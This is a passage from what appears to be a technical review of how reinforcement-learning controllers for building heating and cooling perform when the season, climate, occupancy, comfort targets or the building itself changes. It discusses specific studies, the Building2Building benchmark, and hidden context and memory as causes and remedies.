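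Kathirgamanathan, Mangina and Finn (2021), in *Development of a Soft Actor Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach*, found that a SAC controller saved less on energy costs in a new season. The controller chose the cooling setpoint of a simulated 12-storey office in Rome, where the electricity price varied through the day. It learned to cool the building in the early morning, when electricity was cheap, to reduce cooling later. After 50 training passes through April, May and June, the policy cut the energy cost of a working week in July by 9.7% compared with a preset timetable of setpoints. The policy used for September had gone through the same three months only once, with more frequent updates. It cut the cost of the first working week by 3.4%, from €5,729 to €5,535. Neither policy made the building less comfortable than the timetable did.

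The fall from 9.7% to 3.4% cannot be attributed to the change of season alone. The two figures belong to different policies, although Kathirgamanathan and colleagues report that the two performed comparably in July. They also chose the training settings using scores from that same July week, and not from September, which makes the July result too favourable. There may also be less to save in a September week. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues conclude that the policy generalises to a new season "to a limited extent" and would need retuning or experience of that season to perform at its best.

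Some designs avoid the problem by using a separate policy for each season. In *Deep reinforcement learning-based control of thermal energy storage for university classrooms*, Buscemi, Cuomo and colleagues (2025) trained one SAC policy for heating and another for cooling. The building switches between heating and cooling on fixed dates in April and October, so each policy runs only in its own part of the year.

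### A new climate, and weather outside the file

Policies that Manjavacas and colleagues moved between three climates performed 1% to 14% worse than local specialists. Other studies have compared transferred policies only with rule-based control, and their results vary a good deal by place. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues ran their single-pass Rome policy in eight other cities for the first working week of July. It saved more in Cairo than in Rome, and it saved 5.5% in Datong in northern China and 4.1% in Miami. In the remaining cities the savings were negligible or discomfort rose considerably, as in Darwin and Vancouver. July is the cooler dry season in Darwin, so that test changed the season as well as the climate.

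Buscemi and colleagues tested their policies in three other Italian climates without retraining them. The building, a block of four lecture rooms in Turin, has rooftop solar panels and a heat pump that heats or chills a 12-cubic-metre water tank. The policy decides when the heat pump runs. Over a summer month in Turin, it cut the electricity bill by about 15%, from €1,059 to €903, compared with a rule that switches the heat pump on and off at fixed tank temperatures. The saving was 11.2% on the hot island of Lampedusa and 15.8% in Alpine Bolzano. In winter, it was 5.8% in Turin and 5.4% in Bolzano.

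Buscemi and colleagues kept the networks' weights the same but adjusted how the inputs were scaled in each place, so that the range expected in the local climate always ran from 0 to 1. If the outdoor temperature ranged from −10 to 35 °C in Turin and from 5 to 35 °C in Lampedusa, for example, a reading of 20 °C would reach the policy as 0.67 in Turin and 0.5 in Lampedusa. This keeps the inputs within the range used in training, but someone has to know the new climate in advance. The policies also received forecasts of outdoor temperature and electricity prices, which many building controllers lack.

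Savings can also come with weaker temperature control. When Buscemi and colleagues ran the Turin policies with the much higher electricity prices of 2022, the summer saving rose to 24.5%, but the water in the tank was sometimes more than 6 °C above its upper limit. They suggest that letting the water get warmer may have contributed to the saving, because the heat pump then switched on less often.

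None of these tests included a heatwave or a projected future climate. The closest substitute is Lampedusa, where the same heat pump had to meet a larger cooling load. Cairo is a poorer substitute because the simulator sized the office's equipment to suit each city, whereas Rome's office would have to get through a heatwave with its existing chillers. If those chillers were already at full power on the hottest afternoon, the policy could help only by cooling the building beforehand, and training on a typical year is unlikely to have taught it to do so.

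### Three meanings of changed occupancy

"Changed occupancy" can mean a different heat load, timetable or comfort target. Each affects a policy differently, and a study that changes two at once cannot show which one caused the result.

People give off heat, so the *heat load* depends on how many are in the room. Buscemi and colleagues allow 115 watts per student, so a full lecture room of 220 students produces about 25 kilowatts. The four rooms together produce about 100 kilowatts, roughly half of what the heat pump can remove when cooling. A policy trained on half-empty rooms would have to handle a much larger load if a popular course filled them, even during the same hours.

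A policy can fail when the same people start coming at different hours. If it has learned to heat rooms in time for an 8:30 opening and lectures move to 7:00, the first students will arrive in a cold room. Giving the policy a live count of occupants would not solve this, because the count rises only when the room should already be warm. The policy would need the new timetable in advance, or enough experience of running under it.

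A different *comfort target* changes the reward, so actions that used to score well may now score badly. Targets can change with a new tenant, and they can also move with the season. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe two conventions. One fixes the indoor temperature at 20 °C in winter and 24 °C in summer. The other, adaptive comfort, calculates a target from the recent average outdoor temperature:

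target = 0.31 × average outdoor temperature + 17.8

Under the adaptive convention, the target indoor temperature rises from about 22.5 to 25.6 °C when the outdoor average rises from 15 to 25 °C. The target for a building that follows this convention therefore changes whenever a change in the weather lasts long enough to shift the outdoor average.

Occupants also open windows, which speeds up heat loss much as poorer insulation would. In *Energy Management of a Residential Heating System through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Brandi, Coraci and colleagues included a probabilistic model of window opening when they tested SAC on a home's heating.

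### Random occupancy in three cities

There is less evidence on occupancy than on weather. Nkashama, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Sequence Policy Distillation with Dataset Aggregation for Deployable Multi-Objective HVAC Control*, note that only a few studies have systematically tested controllers across both climates and occupancy patterns. They did so in a simulated small office. They trained a DDPG policy under Seoul weather, then trained a recurrent network to imitate it. The recurrent network uses the last two hours of readings instead of only the latest ones. Its training used a fixed occupancy schedule, which they replaced in the test with occupancy drawn at random between 0 and 100% during office hours.

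They counted how often carbon dioxide exceeded 1,000 parts per million, a sign of too little fresh air, and how often a standard comfort formula predicted that more than 10% of people would be dissatisfied. The table gives both as a percentage of all time steps.

| City | High CO₂, fixed schedule | High CO₂, random occupancy | Discomfort, fixed schedule | Discomfort, random occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
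| Phoenix | 1.3 | 6.2 | 46.3 | 36.9 |
| San Francisco | 2.6 | 9.8 | 44.5 | 31.8 |
| Edmonton | 6.5 | 10.5 | 72.1 | 60.1 |

Random occupancy worsened air quality in every city but reduced discomfort. The cause is hard to identify because the number of people may have changed along with the hours they were present. A random draw between 0 and 100% averages about half occupancy, and Nkashama and colleagues do not give the average of the fixed schedule.

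Climate affected comfort more than occupancy did. Under the fixed schedule, discomfort was 28 percentage points higher in Edmonton than in San Francisco, while switching to random occupancy changed it by 9 to 13 points within a city. But discomfort was frequent everywhere, so these results are weak evidence of how well a good controller would cope with a new schedule.

### Input variables and continued training

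Two studies from the Polytechnic University of Turin tested one heating policy under several kinds of change and compared two ways of using it. *Static deployment* keeps the policy's weights frozen (zero-shot transfer), while *dynamic deployment* continues to train the policy on new data during use.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning to optimise indoor temperature control and heating energy consumption*, Brandi, Piscitelli and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to choose the temperature of the water supplied to an office's heating system. They used deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the return from each action and the controller normally picks the action with the highest estimate. They tested the policy in four scenarios that varied the weather, the occupancy pattern and the indoor setpoint. The baseline combined fixed rules with a water temperature that depended on the weather.

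They also trained policies with two sets of input variables, only one of which was "adaptive", meaning that it described the building in relation to the control objectives. For example, a policy that receives only the room temperature, and was trained only at a setpoint of 21 °C, can learn that 20 °C calls for a little more heat. If the setpoint then moves to 23 °C, the input is still 20, so the policy adds only a little heat. If the input is instead the room temperature minus the setpoint, it changes from −1 to −3, and the policy can use what it learned about rooms that were three degrees too cold.

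Brandi and colleagues found that, with well-chosen inputs, the policy used 5% to 12% less heating energy than the baseline and controlled the temperature better, whether its weights were frozen or it continued training. With poorly chosen inputs, the policy needed continued training to perform well. Some of the apparent need to retrain therefore came from information that the designers had left out.

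Coraci, Brandi and colleagues (2021), in *Online Implementation of a Soft Actor-Critic Agent to Enhance Indoor Temperature Control*, found a clearer benefit from continued training. Their SAC policy also controlled the hot-water temperature in a simulated office, but it started with no earlier training, as if newly installed in a real building. It began to outperform the rule-based baseline after two weeks. They then created eight scenarios by changing the weather, the setpoint, the occupancy schedule or the heat capacity inside the building.

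Averaged over the scenarios, the policy that continued to train had 75% less accumulated temperature violation than the baseline and 48% less than the policy with frozen weights. These averages imply that the frozen policy had about half the baseline's violations.

Continued training also used slightly more energy, so some of the gain in comfort may have come from heating more. The average covers changes in weather, occupants, setpoints and the building itself, so it does not show which of them made continued training worthwhile. Both studies changed occupancy as one scenario among several, so there is little evidence about occupancy alone. Continued training can also make a policy worse.

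### Comfort targets that move

In the five-zone office, the comfort range moves up at the start of June, so a room at 21.5 °C is comfortable on 31 May and 1.5 °C too cold the next day. SAC adapted poorly to this change. Under New York weather, Manjavacas and colleagues found that room temperatures under SAC were at worst about 1.6 °C above the comfort range and about 2.4 °C below it, with the larger deviations in summer.

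The cap on SAC's heating setpoint explains only the first 0.5 °C of the deviation. The room was at 20.6 °C, 2.4 °C below the summer minimum of 23 °C, and the highest permitted setpoint, 22.5 °C, would have turned the heating on well before that. The reward also did little to discourage heating, since it left out gas. The policy was apparently using setpoints that suited the rest of the year better than the summer.

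The same change happened in each of the 20 training years, so this was not a failure to generalise to unseen conditions. But the policy never received the comfort range as an input. It had to infer the range from the month, which is one of 20 inputs and changes only slightly between May and June. An input giving the distance to the current comfort range would have made the task easier, as in the setpoint example above.

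An earlier experiment moved the target without giving the policy any sign that it had moved. Nagy, Kazmi and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Space Heating*, simulated a building with a heat pump that could run at six power levels, from 0 to 2,000 watts, chosen once an hour. They compared two kinds of learning:

- *Model-free* learning estimates the return of each action directly from experience. PPO, SAC, TD3 and deep Q-learning all work this way.
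- *Model-based* learning trains a network to predict the next indoor temperature. A planner then tries out sequences of actions on that network and picks the one with the best predicted reward.

Nagy and colleagues raised the temperature setpoint, then lowered it, then put it back. The model-based controller adjusted quickly, but the model-free controller was so slow that the setpoint had changed again by the time it began to adapt.

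Moving the setpoint did not change how the building heats up, so the temperature predictions were still correct, and the planner only had to score them against the new limits. The model-free network had learned returns that were calculated with the old limits. Suppose the room is at 20 °C and the lowest comfortable temperature rises from 19 to 21 °C. Under the reward that Nagy and colleagues used, the comfort penalty for that hour goes from 0 to 5.4. But the network's only inputs were recent indoor temperatures and the current outdoor temperature, which are the same in both cases, so it gave the same estimates as before. They stayed wrong until enough new experience had changed its weights.

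The experiment is often relevant to real thermostats, which people adjust frequently, but it does not show that model-free learning must fail when a setpoint moves. Nagy and colleagues expected their model-free controller to learn shifting limits if it had enough data. Brandi and colleagues also used a model-free method, and their results suggest that better inputs could remove much of the delay without retraining.

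The model-based controller also kept its advantage only if the building behaved as before. In a further test, Nagy and colleagues switched on a backup controller that overrode the heat pump whenever the room left the comfort range. The model-free controller learned a good policy under these conditions, while the model-based controller's prediction network never learned to account for the overrides and its planner kept issuing bad commands.

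## When the building or its equipment changes

New windows or extra insulation change how a building responds to heat, but the controller keeps the same inputs and outputs. The old policy can still run after such a *parameter change*, though it may perform badly. A *structural change* alters the number of zones, sensors or actuators (the fans, valves and dampers that carry out commands). For example, if an owner divides a large room in two, the building gains a temperature sensor and perhaps an air damper. The old policy has no input for the new sensor and no output for the new damper.

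The number of inputs is fixed because an ordinary network begins by multiplying the readings by a grid of weights with one column for each reading, so a grid with 13 columns cannot process 25 readings. Developers can pad shorter lists with zeros to make the number of inputs match, but each position must also keep its meaning. If a policy was trained with a bedroom's temperature in the ninth position, it will treat the attic's temperature as the bedroom's in a building that puts the attic's there.

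A missing sensor causes the same problem. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, trained a policy in a simulated copy of a house in Madrid. The real house turned out to lack two of the readings the policy used, diffuse sunlight and the temperature of the water returning to the heat pump, so they had to train the policy again without those readings.

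### Six building types and four kinds of test

Taboga and colleagues designed Building2Building to cover both parameter and structural changes. They generated 1,000 versions of each of six building types and reserved about a tenth for testing. The houses follow the statistics of Québec's housing stock and are all in one climate zone. The commercial buildings are in 16 places across North America and vary in size, window area, insulation and air leakage. The random variations stay within the building code, which requires tighter construction in colder places, so the collection will contain few draughty offices in very cold cities.

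Each benchmark score is a controller's return divided by the return of a reactive controller. Lower scores are better, and a score below 1 means the controller did better than the reactive one. The last two columns of the table give the median score of PPO specialists in eight test buildings of each type. The target was a constant 21 °C, and there was no penalty for energy use.

| Building type | Zones | Controls | Readings | Specialists, winter | Specialists, summer |
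|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1 | 2 | 9–11 | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Restaurant | 2 | 4 | 10 | 0.26 | 1.12 |
| Warehouse | 3 | 5 | 10 | 1.03 | 2.32 |
| Retail store | 5 | 9 | 12 | 2.42 | 2.62 |
| Small office | 5 | 10 | 13 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| Medium office | 15 | 36 | 25 | 2.80 | 1.65 |

The reward penalises the square of the temperature error, which exaggerates differences between controllers. A score of 0.09 means the typical error was about 30% of the reactive controller's, since 0.3 squared is 0.09. In summer, the house specialists scored worse than the reactive controller in all eight houses. Taboga and colleagues also varied the temperature schedule and the weight on energy. Across the 48 combinations of building type, season and task, the median specialist beat the reactive controller in only 15. Taboga and colleagues had tuned the reactive controller's settings on the test buildings,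 which gave it some advantage.

The benchmark defines four kinds of test:

- *Goal adaptation* keeps the building and changes the reward, using the six tasks described earlier.
- *Dynamics adaptation* keeps the building type and the controls but varies climate, size and construction. There is one version each for houses, small offices and medium offices.
- *Action-space transfer* keeps the building and adds or removes controls. In a building with five separate units, for example, the policy trains with control of the airflow only (five outputs) and must then also set the temperature of the supplied air (ten outputs), or the reverse.
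- *Cross-domain generalisation* changes the building type, for example from a retail store to a warehouse or from a small office to a medium one.

Taboga and colleagues ran transfer experiments on dynamics adaptation, using the houses, and on a version of cross-domain generalisation.

### One hundred specialists and two general policies

In the house experiment, the policy had to hold a constant temperature through 90 days of winter, with a new decision every five minutes and no penalty for energy. It controlled the flow of air into the house and the temperature of that air. Taboga and colleagues used PPO to train three kinds of policy, each for 4 million steps:

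- *Specialists*: 100 policies, each trained only in one of the 100 test houses.
- *The uninformed policy*: one policy that moved to a new training house after every episode.
- *The informed policy*: the same, but with five extra inputs describing the house. These were its floor area, its year of construction, the number of actuators, the number of heating and cooling units, and the number of warm-up phases in the simulation.

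They trained the uninformed and informed policies with nine seeds each. The specialists' median score was substantially better than that of the informed policy, which in turn did better than the uninformed one. The paper shows the medians as bars without printed values, but the chart's scale runs to 8, with the reactive controller at 1. This suggests that the uninformed policy accumulated several times the reactive controller's penalty in a typical house. The specialists in the table's eight houses scored between 0.03 and 0.18, which is a good guide to the specialists' median, although those policies trained for 5 million steps.

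Part of the specialists' lead comes from practice. Each specialist trained for four million steps, or about 154 winters, in the house where it was later tested. The two general policies trained for the same number of steps across roughly 150 houses, with about one winter in each, and never trained in a test house. Longer training might have narrowed the gap. The experiment cannot separate the effect of too little practice from the difficulty of controlling many houses with one set of weights.

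The comparison between the informed and uninformed policies is more reliable because both had the same amount of training on the same houses. The extra inputs evidently helped, as expected, because two houses can give identical readings but need different amounts of heat. However, none of the five inputs directly measures insulation or heat capacity. Construction year is a rough guide to insulation, and the number of actuators probably added little, since every house had two controls.

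The choice of controls may also explain why the general policies did so badly. The invented house from the first section has a thermal resistance of 0.005 °C per watt, so it needs 6,200 watts to stay at 21 °C when it is −10 °C outside. In a house with half the resistance, 6,200 watts would maintain only 5.5 °C. A policy that chooses a thermostat setpoint is largely protected from supplying the wrong amount of heat, because the equipment keeps heating until the room reaches the setpoint. A policy that sets airflow and air temperature has to make the correction itself. It receives the room temperature as an input, but it learned from other houses how strongly to respond.

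### The houses where transfer failed

Taboga and colleagues also plotted the root-mean-square temperature error in each house, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight. All three kinds of policy usually kept the temperature near the target, but the two general policies made large errors in a few of the 100 houses, where transfer failed. The chart's scale extends to 14 °C, so the worst errors were probably large enough to make a house unlivable in a Québec winter.

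The specialists performed consistently in all 100 houses, so the failures came from the transfer and not from houses that were impossible to control with this equipment. BEAVER's insulation test covered only five settings, so it was unlikely to reveal such rare failures.

Taboga and colleagues do not identify what the failed houses had in common, but it may have been low heat capacity. They suspect this also explains the occasional large errors of their reactive controllers, which used the same settings for many buildings, because small buildings with little thermal mass are more sensitive to those settings. In a house with a heat capacity of 20 million joules per °C, 3,000 watts of excess heat for five minutes raises the temperature by less than 0.05 °C. With a tenth of that capacity, the rise is 0.45 °C, and six such mistakes in a row would overheat the house by almost 3 °C in half an hour.

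If heat capacity is the cause, floor area and construction year would only partly indicate it, which would be consistent with the informed policy also having a long tail. A policy with memory could instead estimate heat capacity from how quickly the house has responded so far. Boitel and Zhang built their controller on that idea.

### Zones and devices as nodes

A policy for buildings of different shapes needs a network whose weights do not depend on the number of zones. Taboga and colleagues adapted Amorpheus, a design other researchers had developed for simulated robots with different bodies. Their version represents each zone and each piece of equipment as a node. The weather, the calendar and the energy meter also have nodes, which supply readings but receive no commands.

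The network belongs to the *transformer* family, best known from language models, in which every item in a collection can draw on information from every other item. For a node v of type t(v), with readings s_v, the calculation is:

z_v = encoder_t(v)(s_v)

o = transformer(z)

a_v = decoder_t(v)(o_v)

The encoder converts a node's readings into a list of numbers, z_v, which has the same length for every type of node. All zones share one encoder, all units of a given kind share another, and so on. The transformer then updates each node's list by mixing in information from the others, using weights it calculates from the lists' contents, so a unit's node can pick up the temperature of a cold room and the outdoor temperature. A decoder for each type turns the updated list into commands, a_v, and the software joins all the nodes' commands into one list for the building.

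The policy needs no new weights to go from five zones to 15, because it uses the same zone encoder for each zone. A new type of equipment is harder to handle. Of the six building types, only the warehouse has baseboard heaters, so a policy trained without warehouses would have no trained decoder for them.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning for HVAC Systems Control* (2025) describes another way to handle a varying number of controls, in which one network generates the weights of a building model for each control arrangement.

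### Twenty unseen buildings

Taboga and colleagues trained one node-based policy on retail stores, restaurants, small offices and medium offices. Training lasted a million steps, all in winter, with a target temperature that changed over time and no penalty for energy use. The policy was trained on four buildings at once, one of each type, and the researchers replaced all four after every ten updates.

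They then tested the policy on 20 unseen buildings, five of each type. It could control all of them and beat the reactive controller in some. The paper again shows the scores only as bars, but the charts' scales indicate them roughly. The scale for retail stores ends at about 1, so the policy can't have done much worse than the reactive controller in any of the five stores. The scales for both kinds of office run to 4, which suggests that the policy did several times worse in at least one office of each kind.

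Surprisingly, the shared policy seems to have controlled its five retail stores better than the specialists, each trained for a single store, controlled theirs. With a target that followed occupancy, also in winter and without an energy penalty, the eight retail specialists had a median score of 2.28 and a best score of 1.54. The comparison is only weak evidence, because the stores and test periods were different and the target schedules may have been too. A plausible explanation is that all five zones of a store train the same zone encoder, whereas an ordinary network has to learn about each zone separately.

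All 20 buildings in the test belonged to types that the policy had trained on, so the test shows transfer to new buildings but not to new types of building. The results also come from only one trained policy.

### A house that gets leakier

A building can also deteriorate while its controller stays the same. Manjavacas and colleagues tested this in their underfloor-heating study before turning to the house in Madrid. They simulated a two-storey semi-detached house in Stockholm, where a heat pump warms water that flows under the floors of five rooms. Every half hour, the policy chose a water temperature between 25 and 45 °C and how far to open the valve for each room. They trained it with truncated quantile critics (TQC), an off-policy method related to SAC, over 100 simulated heating seasons with randomly varied weather and setpoints.

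They then ran the trained policy in versions of the house with worse materials, different windows, more air leakage or a combination of these. The worse materials conducted heat 10 to 20% more easily and were 5 to 10% thinner, so each layer's thermal resistance was 14 to 25% lower. One set of windows lost heat about four times as fast as the originals but also let in twice as much of the sun's heat. Air leakage rose from 0.1 air changes per hour to as much as 0.3.

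Comfort held up well, with an average deviation from the comfort range of about 0.1 °C in most versions and roughly 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 °C in the others. Energy use rose in every degraded version. The reward encouraged the controller to use more energy to maintain comfort, because it divided the energy penalty by √(1 + D), where D is the average discomfort in degrees. When the rooms were 3 °C outside the comfort range on average, the energy penalty was halved.

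An average over five rooms can hide a large error in one of them, since 0.5 °C could mean that one room was 2.5 °C too cold and the other four were on target. The figures are also hard to compare with the policy's ordinary performance. In an earlier evaluation in the undamaged house, the same policy deviated by 0.30 °C on average, more than in most of the damaged versions. This may be because a leakier house overheats less on sunny days, when the policy made some of its largest errors, but the two evaluations may also have used different setpoints.

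### From one house to another

In *Evaluating the adaptability of reinforcement learning based HVAC control for residential houses* (2020), researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States trained a policy on one house model and ran it on others, with different comfort settings, because they considered an accurate model of every house too expensive to build. The policy cut costs by about 30% against the baseline in simulation and by up to 21% in a real house.

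The policy turned the cooling on or off in each of two zones by setting the thermostat slightly below or above the current room temperature. These commands work much the same way in any house with two thermostats, whatever its insulation, which may have made the transfer easier than in Building2Building. The savings are measured against the baseline, so they don't show how much more a policy trained for each house would have saved.

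In *How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (Building Energy Research Laboratory, Columbia University, 2025), Matthew Kerr and Bianca Howard made four simulation models of a test house, with rates of heat loss that differed by roughly 30%, and trained a policy on each. All four policies kept the real house within 1 °C of the setpoint, even though it had more thermal mass than any of the models assumed. The policies had learned different strategies, and Kerr and Howard caution that an accurate model may matter more for tasks such as shifting energy use to cheaper hours.

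In Madrid, Manjavacas and colleagues ran their retrained policy in the occupied house for 13 days, from 24 March to 5 April 2026, without further training. Temperatures mostly stayed within the comfort limits and exceeded them by less than 1 °C in the worst zone. That overheating came mainly from sunshine, since the floor valves were already closed. The mild weather made this an easy test of heating, and no other controller was run for comparison.

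### Comfort at the price of more energy

The Stockholm policy kept the damaged house comfortable by using more energy. Whether that counts as generalisation depends on how much of the extra energy was unavoidable.

If the invented house loses 20% of its thermal resistance, the heating needed at 0 °C outside rises from 3,000 to 4,050 watts. No controller can avoid this increase without letting the house get colder.

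A controller can still waste electricity in meeting that demand, because heat pumps are less efficient when they supply hotter water. Suppose the pump delivers 3 watts of heat per watt of electricity with moderately warm water, but only 2.7 with hotter water. The undamaged house needs 1,000 watts of electricity. In the damaged house, a specialist that keeps the water moderately warm needs 1,350 watts, while a transferred policy that uses hotter water needs 1,500. Of the extra 500 watts, 350 are due to the building and 150 to the policy, and only those 150 count towards the generalisation gap.

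Manjavacas and colleagues compared the damaged houses only with the undamaged one, without specialists, so their figures cannot separate the two parts.

Keeping the rooms comfortable is also a modest achievement by itself, since an ordinary thermostat can do so in a leaky house by running the heating for longer. The Stockholm policy did generalise in the sense that it still kept the rooms comfortable after the damage, whereas the general policies in Building2Building did not keep every house comfortable. But people install learned controllers mainly to use less energy than a thermostat at the same comfort, and the Stockholm experiment did not test whether the policy still did so after the damage. The house experiment in Building2Building did not penalise energy use, so a policy could waste any amount of energy without lowering its score.

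Raisch, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *Very Exciting*, scored comfort and heating together, but they used model predictive control (MPC) instead of a learned policy. They trained a neural network on data from 64 simulated houses to predict indoor temperature, then used it without further training to plan heating for 32 unseen houses, which differed in insulation, thermal mass, window area, size and weather. The score penalised deviations from the comfort range, the level of heating and abrupt changes in heating. They sized each heater to its house and measured heating as a share of the heater's maximum power, so a leaky house did not score worse merely because it needed more heat.

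Their controller's cost was 36.9% lower than that of a conventional feedback controller. It was also 6.4% lower than that of MPC with a simpler, linear model, which was close to a specialist because it learned from the test house's own data. The transferred model outperformed this linear model only when the training data included periods of deliberately varied heating. Data from ordinary thermostat operation were not enough, because they cover little beyond the temperatures near the setpoint.

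All 32 test houses had a single zone, and their wall insulation, thermal mass, window area and size lay within the ranges covered in training. The result therefore applies to changes within those ranges, and a house with an extra zone would still need a different model.

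## Why a policy fits one setting and fails in another

A policy can score lower in a new building for several reasons. It may lack information about the building, or rely on a pattern that held only in training. It may encounter temperatures it never trained on. Its reward may have set a different trade-off between energy and comfort, or its simulator may have been inaccurate. These causes need different remedies, and experiments can often separate them when the score alone cannot. All of them can affect a policy whose weights stay fixed, whereas forgetting happens only when training continues.

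### Two buildings at 17 °C

An office has to be at 21 °C when people arrive. It is 17 °C inside and 0 °C outside, and the heating supplies 8 kW. The thermal resistance R is 5 K/kW (a kelvin is the same step in temperature as a degree Celsius), so with the heating on for long enough the office would approach 40 °C. For this case, the heat balance from the first section has the solution

T(t) = 40 − 23 · e^(−t/RC)

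where t is the number of hours since the heating came on. The office reaches 21 °C after RC · ln(23/19) hours, or about 0.19 × RC. With a heat capacity C of 2 kWh/K, that is about 1.9 hours. With 6 kWh/K, as in a building with a lot of concrete, it is about 5.7 hours.

A policy trained in the light building learns to start heating 1.9 hours before people arrive. In the heavy building, that leaves the office at about 18.4 °C. A policy trained in the heavy building makes the opposite mistake and warms the light building almost four hours too early, which wastes about 3 kWh of heat every morning.

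Suppose a policy controls the heating in two buildings, a light one and a heavy one with a higher heat capacity, and receives only the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the time. Four hours before people arrive, all three readings are the same in both buildings, but the heating should be off in the light one and already on in the heavy one. The policy has to do the same thing in both, so it is wrong in at least one. Longer training or a larger network does not fix this. Heat capacity is *hidden context* here, meaning a fixed fact about the building that affects the best action but is missing from the inputs.

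Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADAPT* that sensors in real buildings do not measure the heat stored in walls, floors and furniture. This stored heat changes from hour to hour, so current readings are incomplete even in the building where the policy was trained.

Past readings can supply some of the missing information. If the heating goes off in the evening at 21 °C, the light building cools to 17 °C in 2.1 hours and the heavy one in 6.3 hours. But the cooling rate depends only on the product RC. A third building with R = 2.5 K/kW and C = 4 kWh/K cools as fast as the light one, but 8 kW of heating cannot warm it above 20 °C. To tell those two apart, the policy also needs a record of how the temperature responded to heating.

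### Memory as a remedy for hidden context

For more than a decade, building researchers have given controllers past data to make up for quantities that are not measured. *Learning Agent for a Heat-Pump Thermostat With a Set-Back Strategy* (2015) added past indoor temperatures and past heating actions to the controller's inputs because the temperature of the walls and roof could not be measured. The past actions indicate how much energy has gone into the building. *PhysQ* (2022) likewise uses a sequence of past observations to make up for unmeasured thermal mass.

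A history is useful only if the learning method can extract the relevant information from it. *Direct Load Control of Thermostatically Controlled Loads Based on Sparse Observations* (2017) tested this on a simulated home with a heat pump, where the controller could measure neither the air temperature nor the temperature of the building's mass. A method based on decision trees did only 1.5% better than no control. A recurrent and a convolutional neural network, both suited to sequences, produced policies closer to the one that used the full state. But a closer policy did not always perform better, since an ordinary network outperformed the convolutional one.

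*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the preheating example. The result applies to two hidden settings that share an observation which every good policy reaches with probability at least ρ. The good actions at that point are different in the two settings, and in each setting they are worth at least ε more than any other action. Let γ be the discount factor and T the latest step at which the policy reaches the shared observation. If the policy's loss is below ½ργ^T ε in both settings, its memory at that point must differ between them. With identical memory, the policy would choose its actions with identical probabilities, and so would be wrong at least half the time in one of the settings.

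Their experiment used a corridor that ends in a fork. In some episodes the "up" and "down" commands were swapped, and nothing in the observation indicated this. An ordinary network reached the goal in 19% of episodes, below the 50% it would get by always choosing the same command, because the contradictory experience kept it from settling on either one. A network that received the last three steps succeeded in 88% of episodes, and two recurrent networks in 75% and 78%. An ordinary network whose input showed whether the commands were swapped succeeded every time, but a recurrent network with the same information succeeded in only 78% of episodes. The recurrent networks therefore probably did worse because they were harder to train, not because they lacked information.

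Memory also has to contain something informative. When the agent first reached the fork, Yamin and colleagues could do no better than chance at predicting the swap from any network's internal values. After the agent had tried one branch and returned, they could predict it with 97% to 100% accuracy for the networks with memory.

The same kind of test would work in buildings. Researchers could train three policies on one mixture of light and heavy buildings. The first would get only current readings, the second would get a history as well, and the third would get the values of R and C. If hidden context causes the loss, the second and third policies should recover most of it. If the third still does badly, the loss has another cause. Taboga and colleagues ran part of this test and found that a policy given facts about its house did better than one without them.

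### When the current readings are enough

A controller does not always need memory when a building's properties vary. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) shows that the current state can already reveal the hidden context. In one simulation, a hidden wind pushes an agent across a grid. Smirnov and colleagues calculated how much knowing the wind would improve a prediction of the agent's next position. Averaged over all positions away from the walls, with every wind equally likely, the benefit was 0.871 on their scale. At the positions the agent visited, it was only 0.077, because the wind had already pushed the agent to one side and its position was good evidence of the wind's direction. When they moved the agent to a random position every two steps, the benefit rose to 0.723.

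Something similar can happen in a building. If the heating always goes off at 22:00 with the office at 21 °C, and the outside temperature stays at 0 °C, the light building is at 11.5 °C at 04:00 and the heavy one is at 17.2 °C. A policy can therefore infer the heat capacity from the temperature and the time, without memory. The preheating example ruled this out by setting both buildings to 17 °C at the same hour. In practice this inference is unreliable, because a late meeting or a mild night also changes the temperature at 04:00.

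Good control can keep every building near 21 °C, and the indoor temperature then no longer reveals how the buildings differ. The power needed to hold that temperature still reveals the insulation, but not the heat capacity. Smirnov and colleagues tested prediction under random actions, so their figures do not show how much memory would help a trained policy control a building.

A policy can also act well without fully identifying its building. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) distinguishes the information needed to identify a context from the information needed to act well in it. For example, two buildings with different insulation and heat capacity may need the same preheating time, so a policy that only chooses when to start heating can treat them alike.

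### The epistemic POMDP

Adding every relevant fact to the inputs solves the problem of hidden context, but the policy must still generalise to new values of those inputs. If it receives the exact values of R and C but has trained in only five buildings, it may not have learned what to do with the new combination in a sixth.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that limited training turns even a fully observed problem into a partially observed one. They call the result an *epistemic POMDP*. "Epistemic" refers to uncertainty that comes from a lack of data, and a POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process. The argument has five steps:

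1. In training, the policy observes everything relevant but experiences only some of the possible contexts.
2. Many different Markov decision processes fit that experience equally well and disagree about the contexts outside it. A prior probability for each process, updated with the training experience, gives a distribution over the ones that remain possible.
3. During a test episode, one of these processes is the true one. It stays the same throughout, and no input identifies it. The identity of the process is therefore a hidden part of the state.
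4. If the prior is correct, a policy's expected return in the test equals its expected return in this partially observed problem.
5. The best policy for a partially observed problem generally needs memory. If memory is unavailable, the best policy generally has to choose some actions at random. Standard training looks for the best policy in the training contexts, where a fixed response to each observation is enough.

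A policy can therefore be optimal in every training building and still do poorly in a new one. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the loss in performance can be arbitrarily large, and that a general-purpose bonus for randomness, like SAC's, does not reliably prevent it.

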